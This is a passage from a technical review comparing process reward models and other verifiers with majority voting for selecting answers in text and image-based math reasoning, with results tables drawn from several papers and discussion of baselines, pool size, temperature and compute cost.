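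| Qwen's trained PRM, 7B | 33.8 | 75.8 | 51.4 | 87.8 | 20.0 | 67.5 | 56.1 |
| Qwen's trained PRM, 72B | 38.6 | 77.4 | 55.3 | 87.8 | 23.3 | 72.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen's trained ORM, 72B | 37.5 | 77.7 | 54.1 | 82.0 | 36.7 | 75.0 | 60.5 |

The 7B PRM averaged 67.6 percent at N = 8 and 56.1 percent here, but the two averages cover different tests. The second leaves out GSM8K, College Math and MMLU STEM and adds two hard competitions, AIME and AMC. The vote's average fell almost as much, from 66.2 to 56.3 percent.

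The competition benchmarks have few problems, but each counts for a sixth of the average. On AMC 2023, the 7B PRM solved four fewer of the 40 problems than the vote did. Without that benchmark, its average would have been 1.7 points higher than the vote's. On AIME 2024, the ORM solved four more of the 30 problems than the 72B PRM did. Without AIME, the 72B PRM's average would have been 1.1 points higher than the ORM's.

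Three benchmarks appear in both tests: Minerva Math, the Chinese entrance questions and OlympiadBench. On these, the 7B PRM's average lead over the vote fell from 2.2 points at N = 8 to 0.5 at N = 64, while the 72B PRM's rose from 3.4 to 3.9. The smaller PRM's decline would be expected if it gives very high scores to a few wrong solutions, because a larger pool contains more of them. But the sampling or grading may have changed along with N, since the vote itself fell from 41.2 to 34.6 percent on Minerva Math, and adding votes rarely lowers accuracy that much.

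### Three generators at three pool sizes

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* varies both the generator and N on MATH500. Its PRMs all start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct but learn from different signals. One uses Math-Shepherd's hard Monte Carlo labels. SCAN is designed to remove errors from such labels, and OmegaPRM collects its labels through a tree search. ImplicitPRM scores a step by how much training changed the probability a model gives to its text.

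LCA, the paper's own method, needs only the correctness of final answers. It predicts the probability $p_t$ that the solution contains an error by step t, then combines these into a prediction for the whole solution:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

The steps with the highest error probabilities get the most weight. With α = 1, the value used in the main experiments, error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 combine to 0.52, compared with a plain mean of 0.37. This formula is used only in training. For selection, the LCA, Math-Shepherd and SCAN models use the product of the step scores, while ImplicitPRM and OmegaPRM use the minimum.

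Each cell gives the accuracy at N = 8, 32 and 64, in percent.

| Selector | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 67.8 / 70.2 / 70.6 | 56.6 / 62.2 / 63.2 | 18.2 / 21.0 / 22.8 |
| Math-Shepherd labels | 67.2 / 69.6 / 69.6 | 59.0 / 65.6 / 65.4 | 24.6 / 30.0 / 33.2 |
| SCAN | 67.4 / 69.2 / 69.2 | 59.8 / 65.2 / 66.4 | 26.4 / 31.0 / 33.6 |
| OmegaPRM | 66.2 / 68.0 / 68.4 | 53.4 / 55.4 / 57.4 | 13.4 / 15.2 / 17.2 |
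| ImplicitPRM | 70.4 / 68.2 / 69.2 | 59.4 / 61.0 / 62.8 | 19.0 / 18.4 / 17.6 |
| LCA | 69.0 / 71.4 / 71.4 | 59.4 / 66.0 / 67.8 | 25.0 / 31.2 / 35.4 |

At N = 64, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels beat majority voting by 10.4 points with Mistral as the generator and by 2.2 with Llama, but trailed it by 1.0 with Qwen. Mistral solves fewer than one problem in ten on a single attempt, so its most common answer is usually wrong and a verifier can do much better by finding a rare correct solution. These PRMs also start from a model far better at mathematics than Mistral, so they may often recognise the right answer without following the steps. Qwen2.5-7B solves 65.8 percent of the problems on a single attempt, which makes majority voting much harder to beat.

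LCA beat the vote by an average of 5.0 points over the nine tests, and about two thirds of that lead came from Mistral. Testing only Qwen2.5-7B would have shown a lead of about one point for the same verifier.

The best PRM also depends on N. LCA ranked first with all three generators at N = 32 and N = 64. At N = 8, SCAN ranked first with two generators and ImplicitPRM with the third. With Mistral, ImplicitPRM got worse as N grew, even though the vote improved. This is mathematically possible when a verifier gives its highest scores to wrong solutions.

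*From Correctness to Utility* introduces a verifier designed for a different target. Its Prefix Utility Model (PUM) estimates whether the beginning of a solution helps a model to finish the problem. For training, the team had a group of small models try each problem with and without a given beginning, and defined the gain as

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{solved with the beginning}) - P(\text{solved from scratch}).$$

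The team tested PUM on complete solutions from four generators, with N from 1 to 128. PUM was usually the best selector or close to it, and its advantage was clearest when N was large, where majority vote often stopped improving. The results on AIME 2025 were noisier.

Beam search relies more on the verifier than best-of-N does, because the verifier chooses which partial solutions to continue at every step. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, accuracy with an ordinary PRM fell from 43.2 percent at a search budget of 4 to 23.0 percent at a budget of 100. With PUM, it rose from 57.4 to 73.6 percent over the same budgets. Repeated selection can compound a verifier's mistakes, so accuracy with the PRM would probably fall less in best-of-N.

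### Six generators, averaged over N

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* tests a PRM called RSP that can change its mind about a solution. At each step, RSP estimates the probability $\alpha_t$ that the step breaks a valid solution and the probability $\beta_t$ that it repairs an invalid one. The probability that the solution is valid after step t is

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t.$$

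In one of the paper's examples, a mistaken remark about cancelling a common factor lowers $p_t$ to 0.40. The next step has a break probability of 0.018 and a repair probability of 0.682, which brings $p_t$ back to 0.80. The solution's score is $p_t$ at the last step.

The table gives accuracy on MATH500, averaged over N = 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. The other PRMs also use the score of the last step.

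| Selector | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 43.6 | 69.0 | 65.8 | 77.4 | 79.2 | 51.6 | 64.4 |
| PRM trained on step labels | 57.2 | 74.6 | 76.0 | 80.8 | 79.9 | 46.0 | 69.1 |
| CRM (models the first error) | 58.2 | 77.8 | 79.1 | 83.1 | 82.5 | 52.1 | 72.1 |
| OVM (trained on outcomes) | 60.5 | 75.5 | 77.9 | 84.1 | 83.2 | 62.4 | 73.9 |
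| Qwen's trained PRM, 7B | 60.6 | 77.1 | 79.9 | 83.5 | 82.4 | 61.0 | 74.1 |
| RSP | 61.2 | 76.1 | 78.3 | 84.1 | 83.3 | 63.3 | 74.4 |

Selecting answers with Qwen's 7B PRM raised accuracy over a single attempt by 17.0 points when Llama 3 70B was the generator and by 3.2 points when Qwen3 8B was. RSP had the highest average, but it led Qwen's PRM by 0.3 points, or one or two problems out of 500. Qwen's PRM beat RSP with two of the six generators, by 1.0 and 1.6 points.

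Averaging over N hides whether a verifier gets better or worse as the number of candidates grows. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, ImplicitPRM averaged 61.1 percent with Llama-3.1-8B, and majority voting averaged 60.7 percent. ImplicitPRM led by 2.8 points at N = 8 but trailed by 1.2 at N = 32 and 0.4 at N = 64, so majority voting is the better choice for 64 candidates despite its lower average. The RSP paper reports neither results for each N nor a majority vote, so we can't tell from its table whether any of its PRMs follow the same pattern.

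### Small generators gain most

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) also compared generators in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, using a PRM trained without step labels or reference answers. They inserted "+" and "-" marks into solutions, measured the probability a language model assigned to each possible position of the first error, and trained the PRM to prefer the most probable positions. They scored several solutions together, which gave better results than scoring them one at a time.

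They tested this PRM with five generators and up to 256 candidates on three mathematics benchmarks. With Llama-3.2-1B, a tree search guided by the PRM beat majority vote by 6.9 points and best-of-N by 2.8, so best-of-N beat majority vote by about 4.1 points. By the same calculation, best-of-N's lead with Qwen2.5-1.5B was 2.9 points. The benefit was weaker with the larger generators, where majority vote was a strong baseline and tree search made the results worse.

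Gadetsky and colleagues also compared ten PRMs on eight candidates per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, using three random seeds. The ten averages all fell between 60.0 and 60.8 percent, while pass@8 was 69.1 percent. On Minerva Math, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2.2 points for one PRM, so a ranking of these PRMs from one pool would mean little. The test couldn't separate the PRMs, but they may still differ in how well they check steps.

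### Temperature and diversity

At temperature 0, all N candidates are in principle the same, so random pick, majority vote, pass@N and every verifier give the same accuracy. A higher temperature makes the candidates differ, which tends to raise pass@N but can also lower their average accuracy.

Sampling temperature can change a verifier's lead over majority voting without affecting the verifier. If three of eight candidates have the right answer, the vote fails when the other five share the same wrong answer, but succeeds when a higher temperature leads to five different wrong answers. Random-pick accuracy and pass@8 are the same in both cases, but a verifier that selects a correct solution in both outperforms the vote only in the first.

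The studies above mostly used a temperature of 0.7, but the diversity of their candidate pools can still differ. Many teams also sample only from the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, called top-p. Gadetsky and colleagues set it to 0.8, whereas *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses 0.95 for its Qwen2.5-7B candidates. The lower setting excludes more unlikely tokens and should produce more similar solutions.

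Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team chose the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B for their search experiments because its outputs were more diverse. Pass@8 was 10.3 points above the vote with that generator and 8.5 points above it with the mathematics version. The ORM also gained more over the vote with the general-purpose model. These results give only a rough idea of the effect of diversity, because the two generators also differ in ability.

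### Length limits

A generator that reaches its token limit may stop before it gives an answer. Benchmarks count such a solution as wrong, and a verifier can often recognise it without checking any mathematics. Suppose a quarter of the candidates stop early and 60 percent of the rest are right. Picking at random from all the candidates gets 45 percent, while picking at random from only the finished ones gets 60 percent on problems that have at least one. Majority vote gets the same benefit because an unfinished solution has no answer to count.

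A PRM that judges only steps can also give an unfinished solution a high score if every step so far is correct. This may partly explain the MATH500 results for the distilled DeepSeek model, which solved 51.6 percent of the problems on a single attempt. Selecting among its solutions with the PRM trained only on step labels lowered accuracy to 46.0 percent, while selecting with the one trained on outcomes raised it to 62.4 percent. The single-attempt accuracy is low for a model trained to reason at length, possibly because a tight token limit cut off some solutions.

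Another plausible explanation is that a PRM trained on PRM800K may reject good solutions that contain a corrected mistake. Reasoning models often make a mistake and then correct it, but the annotators of PRM800K stopped labelling at the first error, so the training data contains few examples of recovery. Counting how many of the selected solutions were unfinished would help to separate the two explanations.

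### Mixed generators and familiar ones

Some pools combine solutions from several generators, which can raise pass@N because the generators fail on different problems. A mixed pool also lets a verifier beat random selection by recognising which generator wrote a solution, without checking its steps. Suppose half the candidates come from a generator that is right 80 percent of the time and half from one that is right 40 percent of the time. Picking at random gets 60 percent, while always picking a solution in the stronger generator's style gets 80 percent. Reporting selection accuracy separately for each generator's candidates would reveal this reliance on style.

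A verifier might also do better on solutions from the generator that supplied its training data. Qwen's 7B PRM was trained on solutions by Qwen models, but it showed no clear advantage on Qwen generators in the six-generator study. Compared with RSP, it was 0.2 points better on average with the two Llama generators and about level with the three Qwen3 generators. This is weak evidence against such an advantage, because RSP also starts from a Qwen model and the Qwen3 generators are newer than the ones that produced the PRM's training data.

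*From Correctness to Utility* gives a reason to expect some dependence on the generator. It measured how much the beginning of a solution helped different small models. The average trend was very similar across models, but the benefit in individual cases matched only moderately. The match was closer between models of similar ability. A Monte Carlo label also depends partly on the model that wrote the continuations, so it may suit one generator better than another. A direct test would train one PRM on each of two generators' solutions, then use both PRMs to select from each generator's candidates.

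### Comparisons at equal computation

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared generative verifiers with majority vote at the same total computation, including the computation used for checking. The verifiers write out a check and then give one verdict on the whole solution, so they are not PRMs, but they use about as much computation as PRMs that write checks. The verifier was either the same model as the generator or a fine-tuned copy of it.

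If S is the number of solutions, V the number of checks per solution and λ the length of a check relative to a solution, the cost in units of one solution is

$$C = S(1 + \lambda V).$$

For their fine-tuned verifiers, Singhi and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens per solution and 2,048 per check, so the ratio of check to solution length, λ, is 2. With 32 checks per candidate, generating and checking one candidate takes as much compute as generating 65 unchecked solutions, and eight candidates take as much as 520.

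With 32 checks per solution, the verifier matched the vote on MATH using a quarter as many solutions. But when both methods used the same amount of computation, the vote was better up to a fairly large budget.

| Model and verifier | Test | Computation needed to match the vote | Computation needed for a larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | MATH | 8 times | 128 times, for 3.8% |
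| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times, for almost double the accuracy |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 64 times | 512 times, for 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4 times | 64 times, for 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA-Diamond | – | 256 times, for 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times, for 2.5% |

The vote's accuracy on MATH stopped rising at about 128 solutions, so spending the verifier's extra computation on more voting would have gained nothing beyond that point. The verifier is an inefficient way to match the vote's best accuracy, but in these tests it could exceed it. The size of the gains is uncertain because the test sets are small, with 128 problems from MATH, 64 from GPQA-Diamond and 30 in each AIME. For example, a gain of 2.5 percent on AIME 2025 is less than one problem.

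The pattern itself is more reliable. It appeared with four models, including a reasoning model, and in the tests of ThinkPRM and GenPRM, which also lost their advantage over majority vote when the budget was small. Those two verifiers check individual steps, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on judging solutions as a whole.

How much computation a verifier needs before it beats the vote depends on the difficulty of the problems and on whether the verifier is fine-tuned. On the hardest level of MATH, the fine-tuned Llama verifier improved on the vote by up to 30 percent (relative), much more than on the easiest level. Fine-tuning also reduced the computation needed to reach a given accuracy by a factor of up to 16, compared with prompting the same model. A verifier that seems worth its computation on a hard benchmark after fine-tuning may therefore not seem so on an easy benchmark or without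 fine-tuning.

Singhi and colleagues also looked for the best way to divide a budget. They measured accuracy with up to 128 solutions and 128 checks per solution, found the best combination for each budget, and fitted a curve to the results:

$$S_{\text{best}} \propto C^{0.57}, \qquad V_{\text{best}} \propto C^{0.39}.$$

By these estimates, a budget ten times larger should go towards about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each. A small set of solutions may not include a correct one, and a correct solution is harder to recognise with few checks. The exponents come from one model on one benchmark, although in further experiments with other models it was also better to increase solutions faster than checks.

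PRMs that write nothing use less compute than those that write, but they still add some. A model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, whether it reads or writes the token. Scoring a candidate with a PRM the size of the generator therefore takes roughly as much arithmetic as generating another solution. Qwen's 72B PRM takes about ten times that when it scores solutions from a 7B generator, so best-of-8 with that PRM uses about as much arithmetic as a vote among 90 solutions. The difference in time is smaller, because a model can read many tokens in parallel but has to write them one at a time. Still, the Qwen team's comparison with a vote among eight solutions favors the PRM, because it leaves out the arithmetic the PRM does.

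Computation can also be used to run a larger generator. In the six-generator study, using Qwen's 7B PRM to select from Qwen3 1.7B's solutions gave 79.9 percent accuracy, averaged over pools of 8 to 128 solutions. A single attempt by Qwen3 8B was correct 79.2 percent of the time. If all solutions are equally long, generating and scoring even the smallest pool takes about nine times as much arithmetic as that single attempt.

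## Experiments on questions with images

A solution to a question with an image can misread the image and then reason correctly from the misreading. *VILBENCH* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o1 has to find the perimeter of a parallelogram from a diagram. One solution takes 12 m as the height, calculates a side of 13.9 m and gets a perimeter of 47.7 m. Another takes 12 m as the length of a side and gets the right answer, 44 m. The arithmetic is sound in both, so a verifier has to look at the diagram to choose between them. URSA, a PRM for mathematics with images, scored the wrong solution 0.89 and the right one 0.72. The PRM that Tu and colleagues trained scored the wrong solution 0.76 and the right one 0.82.

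A verifier for questions with images has to check perception as well as logic. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why selection is harder with images than with text alone. Monte Carlo labels can also miss perception errors. With random guessing on a four-option question, at least one of VisualPRM's 16 continuations per step would be right 99 percent of the time, so a step that misreads the image can easily get a positive hard label.

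### VisualPRM's gains and controls

Wang and colleagues trained VisualPRM on about 400,000 solutions containing 2 million steps with Monte Carlo labels. They sampled eight solutions per question from each of six generators, at a temperature of 0.7, and selected the solution with the highest mean step score from each set of eight. The table gives average accuracy (%) on seven benchmarks. Five cover mathematics, LogicVista covers logic, and MMMU covers university-level questions in many subjects.

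| Generator | Single attempt | Selected by VisualPRM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V2.6 (8B) | 29.5 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.4 | 45.1 | 3.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.8 | 41.2 | 8.4 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 36.9 | 45.8 | 8.9 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 44.4 | 50.7 | 6.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 46.0 | 51.9 | 5.9 |

InternVL2.5 models also wrote the solutions in the training data, so VisualPRM may be better at detecting their typical mistakes. This advantage can't explain all of the gains, because MiniCPM gained 8.0 points without it.

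For InternVL2.5-8B, Wang and colleagues report enough controls to show where the gain comes from. (VisualPRM's score is 41.1 here because of a small difference on MMMU.)

| Selector, with eight candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (single attempt) | 32.8 |
| Random pick | 33.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, prompted as a judge | 33.2 |
| InternVL2.5-78B, prompted as a judge | 34.2 |
| Majority vote | 38.8 |
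| ORM | 39.7 |
| VisualPRM | 41.1 |

The untrained judges did little better than chance because they rated most steps as correct. On a step benchmark, the 8B judge had an F1 score of 76.8 for correct steps but only 19.2 for incorrect ones. A judge almost ten times larger improved selection accuracy by only one point.

Majority vote gained 5.8 points over random pick, and VisualPRM gained 8.1. Counting answers, which needs no verifier, therefore achieved nearly three quarters of VisualPRM's gain. The paper's main table compares VisualPRM only with a single attempt, which makes the verifier's contribution look much larger than the 2.3 points it added over majority vote. Wang and colleagues don't report pass@8, so it is unclear how much better a perfect selector would have done.

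Temperature mattered less than the choice of selector over most of the range tested. VisualPRM's accuracy with InternVL2.5-8B was between 40.5 and 41.1 percent at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0, then fell to 38.6 percent at 1.3.

### Up to 128 candidates

Wang and colleagues also increased N to 128 for two generators.

| Generator | Selector | N = 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
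| InternVL2.5-8B | Majority vote | 38.8 | 39.8 | 41.0 | 40.9 | 40.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | ORM | 39.7 | 39.3 | 40.0 | 40.4 | 39.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | VisualPRM | 41.2 | 42.0 | 42.7 | 43.5 | 44.0 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | Majority vote | 33.2 | 34.0 | 34.5 | 35.0 | 35.5 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | ORM | 35.8 | 36.0 | 37.0 | 37.5 | 38.2 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | VisualPRM | 37.5 | 39.1 | 39.9 | 40.0 | 40.4 |

VisualPRM had the highest accuracy at every N with both generators, and its accuracy kept rising as N grew. With InternVL2.5-8B, its lead over the ORM grew from 1.5 points at N = 8 to 4.3 at N = 128. With MiniCPM, the lead grew only from 1.7 to 2.2 points over the same range, so the widening gap may be partly specific to InternVL. The ORM also fell behind majority vote from N = 16 onwards with InternVL2.5-8B.

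This is fairly good evidence that step labels help, because the team trained the ORM and the PRM on nearly the same solutions. For the ORM, they joined the steps together and gave each whole solution one label. However, the PRM got about five labels per solution, so part of its advantage may come from more training signal rather than from learning about steps.

Unlike in the average across benchmarks, majority vote beat VisualPRM on DynaMath at every N with InternVL2.5-8B, by 3.2 points at N = 128. Wang and colleagues report worst-case accuracy for this benchmark, which counts a question as correct only if the model gets every variant of it right. This measure rewards consistency, which majority vote tends to provide. For example, a model with an independent 80 percent chance of getting each of ten variants right would get all ten right 11 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent of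 the time for a model with a 90 percent chance on each.

### Whether the verifier uses the image

A verifier that selects well on questions with images may not be using the images. VisualPRM also works on text alone. With InternVL2.5-8B as the generator, it raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.8 to 66.2 percent, slightly more than its average gain on image questions. It might therefore select well on image questions by checking the written reasoning and arithmetic, while doing little to catch errors in reading the images.

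There is some indirect evidence that the verifier uses the image. At N = 128, VisualPRM's largest lead over majority vote with InternVL2.5-8B was 7.3 points, on a version of MathVerse that puts the whole question inside the image. But a solution to such a question often restates what the image contains, and a verifier could check the rest of the solution against that restatement without using the image. A more direct test would be to score the same candidates again with the image removed or swapped for another. If selection accuracy barely changed, the verifier would be getting most of its information from the text.

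Tu and colleagues found that off-the-shelf vision-language models were less helpful as verifiers on questions that depend more on the image. They tested seven models on five benchmarks, using up to 24 solutions per question from GPT-4o. Each verifier scored every step of a solution from 1 to 5. On MathVerse questions that give most of the information in text, selection raised accuracy from 58.9 percent for a single attempt to 62.0 percent. On questions that rely mainly on the diagram, it lowered accuracy from 51.0 to 48.9 percent. On RealWorldQA, which is about everyday scenes, selection from 16 solutions beat a single attempt with only four of the seven verifiers.

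Random sampling may account for part of the loss on diagram questions. The single attempt used greedy decoding (temperature 0), while the candidates came from random sampling. If sampling made GPT-4o more likely to misread diagrams, the average candidate would be worse than the greedy attempt, and a verifier could beat random pick and still score below 51.0 percent. Tu and colleagues don't report a random-pick baseline, which would settle this.

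Models that answered more questions correctly were not reliably better at verifying steps. Across the seven models, answering accuracy had close to zero correlation with selection accuracy when the models scored steps. GPT-4o answered most accurately but did poorly as a verifier, possibly because it overrates solutions. Seven models are too few to rule out a substantial correlation, but the result is consistent with the failure of the 78B InternVL judge.

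Tu and colleagues also compared the average of all step scores with the score of the final step alone, which they treat as an ORM. The final step's score did better on four of the five benchmarks, by an average of 0.3 points, while the average of all steps did better on RealWorldQA by 1.7 points. On the two benchmarks where they tried other combinations, averaging the last two steps improved on the final step alone by 0.41 and 0.57 points. These differences are small, and the team chose the best combination using the same questions it used to measure the gain.

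ViLBench is a benchmark of 600 questions chosen to need step scoring. The questions kept were those on which six of the models had selected better using all the steps than using only the last, so any advantage for step scoring on the benchmark comes partly from how the questions were chosen. In a follow-up with three of those six models, step scoring led by 3.0 points on GPT-4o's solutions and by 0.3 and 0.9 points on those of two smaller generators, but had no lead on o1's. GPT-4o had also written the solutions used for the filtering. This pattern would be expected if the filter had partly picked out questions where step scoring did well on GPT-4o's solutions by chance.

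Training made the verifiers' accuracy on these questions steadier as N grew. Between N = 8 and N = 16, average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points for each of three untrained judges, but rose by 0.3 points for both URSA and the PRM that Tu and colleagues trained.

### Scoring whole solutions instead of guiding each step

*Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (Ong, Pala and colleagues, 2025) describes PRMs with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 solutions. OpenAI's o4-mini judged the steps, and the team dropped solutions that o4-mini approved but the Monte Carlo estimates did not support. The five test benchmarks were MMMU, MathVista, MathVision and two sets of visual puzzles, PuzzleVQA and AlgoPuzzleVQA.

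They used the same PRMs in three ways:

- Guided search: the generator proposes several next steps, the PRM picks the best one, and the generator continues from there.
- Mean of step scores: the PRM scores each step of each complete solution, and the solution's score is the average.
- Whole-solution scoring: the PRM receives the complete solution as if it were one step and gives a single probability of "+".

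The table gives results for the 7B PRM, averaged over the four benchmarks on which Ong and colleagues compared all the methods.

| Generator | Single attempt | Guided search | Mean of step scores | Whole solution | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.2 | 51.7 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 47.7 | 52.1 | 52.7 | 55.6 | 53.2 |
| Gemma3-27B | 51.3 | 58.9 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 59.7 |

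With all three generators, scoring whole solutions worked better than either way of using step scores, even though Ong and colleagues had trained the PRM to judge steps. They suggest that the complete solution gives the PRM more context. Another problem with guided search is that it commits to a step before the consequences are visible. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it scored lower than a single attempt on AlgoPuzzleVQA.

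Neither way of using step scores beat majority vote with any of the generators. Whole-solution scoring beat the vote by 2.4 points with Gemma3-12B, but the two were within about half a point of each other with the other generators. (The paper's own comparison is slightly more favourable to whole-solution scoring, because it takes the better of two versions of the PRM on each benchmark. The table uses the version with the full training data throughout.)

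Whole-solution scoring isn't better for every PRM. Ong and colleagues ran VisualPRM in both modes on five benchmarks. Whole-solution scoring was 0.6 points better with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the mean of step scores was about one point better with three other generators. The best way to use a PRM therefore seems to depend on its training.

Ong and colleagues also argue that PRMs can reveal reasoning ability that a single attempt hides. On PuzzleVQA, Gemma3-27B improved from 50.8 to 67.6 percent with the 7B PRM, but majority vote reached 69.8 percent. The PRM was therefore not needed to reveal the ability already present in the sampled solutions.

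The same paper allows an unusually direct check of VisualPRM's published gains, because Wang and colleagues and Ong and colleagues both tested VisualPRM with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMMU, MathVista and MathVision, starting from nearly identical single-attempt accuracies. The average gain was 4.0 points in Wang and colleagues' test and 1.3 points in Ong and colleagues' later test. However, VisualPRM chose from different candidates in the later test, because Ong and colleagues had the generator describe the image before reasoning. With the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B, selecting with VisualPRM lowered accuracy on MMMU by 3.6 points.

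### Training on perception errors

Each solution in Ong and colleagues' training data describes the image first and then reasons about it, so the labels show whether an error was in perception or reasoning. Perception accounts for 86 percent of the labelled errors. That share probably overstates how often models misread images in general, because the team stopped labelling at the first error, where perception steps always come first, and because most of the errors come from one set of abstract visual puzzles. Across the six data sources, the perception share ranged from 59 to 96 percent.

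To see whether these labels mattered, the team also trained versions of the PRMs without the solutions that contained perception errors. They tested both versions of each PRM on 1,000 correct image descriptions and 1,000 copies in which GPT-4.1 had changed one detail. Both PRMs trained without those solutions had an F1 score of 33.3, the score a verifier gets by approving every description. When the training data included them, the 3B PRM scored 66.8 and the 7B PRM 70.3.

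Selection improved too, though by much less. The table shows how many points perception training added to average selection accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Generator | 3B PRM | 7B PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Gemma3-27B | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The benefit was larger with the two smaller generators, perhaps because larger ones misread images less often. Removing perception errors also removed most of the mistakes from the training data, so these PRMs had fewer examples of errors overall. That shortage probably doesn't explain the whole benefit, because a PRM trained on a balanced set with less than a third of the flawed solutions selected about as well as one trained on the full set. A cleaner test would remove the same number of flawed solutions at random.

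A PRM that recognised none of the altered descriptions scored only 0.5 to 3.1 points lower on selection than one that often recognised them. Much of the selection on these benchmarks evidently doesn't depend on checking perception, at least not the kind that the altered descriptions test.

### Results from 2026

More recent work has tried to make the scores themselves more reliable. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, point out that a PRM can be too optimistic if a strong model wrote the continuations behind its Monte Carlo labels and a weaker model generates the solutions at test time. Their BayesianPRM has 20 small output layers on top of InternVL3-8B, each predicting the chance of success from a given step. It is therefore a discriminative PRM. A further network estimates how reliable each prediction is,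 and the weights favour predictions that are reliable and low:

$$\text{weight}_m \propto \text{reliability}_m \times e^{-r_m/0.05}.$$

If two equally reliable layers predict 0.9 and 0.7, the lower prediction gets 98 percent of the weight and the combined score is 0.70. The solution's score is the mean of its step scores.

Qiao and colleagues compared BayesianPRM with three other PRMs that start from the same model and use the same training data, an updated version of VisualPRM's. One is trained in the ordinary way, DreamPRM learns how much weight to give each domain in the data, and BetaPRM predicts a range of plausible success rates instead of a single rate. Each PRM selected from 16 candidates on MathVision, MathVerse, MathVista and MMStar, a general benchmark. The table gives average accuracy (%).

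| Selector | InternVL3-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 51.79 | 49.39 |
| Majority vote | 54.32 | 52.19 |
| Standard PRM | 54.96 | 52.24 |
| DreamPRM | 55.58 | 52.30 |
| BetaPRM | 55.65 | 52.35 |
| BayesianPRM | 56.50 | 53.05 |

With Qwen3-VL-8B as the generator, the four PRMs' average scores differed by at most 0.81 points. Three of them beat majority vote by less than 0.2 points on average, and all four scored below it on MathVision. The standard deviation between training runs ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 points on individual benchmarks, so this test can't reliably rank the three weaker PRMs. BayesianPRM's lead is more credible because it had the highest average with both generators.

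BayesianPRM improved the accuracy of the scores much more than it improved selection. With Qwen3-VL-8B, it reduced a measure of overestimation by 26 percent compared with the standard PRM, but improved selection by only 0.81 points. Lowering inflated scores helps selection only when it changes the ranking of a question's candidates.

The Qwen3-VL-8B results also call for some caution. Qwen3-VL-8B is the newer generator, but its single-attempt accuracy on MathVision was 20.1 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for InternVL3-8B. Cut-off solutions or problems reading the final answers could have caused this. If so, the test would partly measure how well the reward model finds solutions with a readable answer.

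In *Nika at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning*, Baxevanakis and Yang (2026) ran a larger test on 4,651 multiple-choice exam questions in 11 languages, with the text of each question inside an image. They used Ong and colleagues' 7B PRM to score whole solutions, and also prompted the generator to judge its own solutions on relevance, logic and agreement with the image. If at least five of the eight candidate solutions to a question gave the same answer, they kept that answer. Otherwise, each verifier chose from the same eight candidates.

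| Selector | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 65.60 | 81.49 |
| Generator as its own judge | 65.60 | 81.01 |
| Ong and colleagues' 7B PRM | 66.05 | 81.40 |

Neither verifier reliably beat the majority vote. With Qwen3.5-4B, the PRM corrected 51 wrong answers but changed 55 correct answers to wrong ones. The rule for deferring to the majority limited how many answers either verifier could change, but it still let them decide the questions where a verifier could help most. Most exam subjects were also unlike the puzzles that make up most of the PRM's training data, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit on mathematics with diagrams.

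The judge's scores barely separated right solutions from wrong ones. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, right solutions averaged 0.713 and wrong ones 0.687, and several candidates tied for first place on 59 percent of the questions. When Baxevanakis and Yang used the PRM to guide a search, it gave image descriptions an average score of 0.96, which also left little room to tell them apart. The search scored 0.39 points lower than majority vote and used more than eight times as much computation.

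Doubling the token limit from 1,024 to 2,048 raised the accuracy of majority vote by 3.7 points, a far larger gain than either verifier gave. Under the lower limit, none of Qwen3.5-4B's eight solutions had a readable answer on 18.4 percent of the questions, often because they had stopped too early.

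## Tests against human step labels

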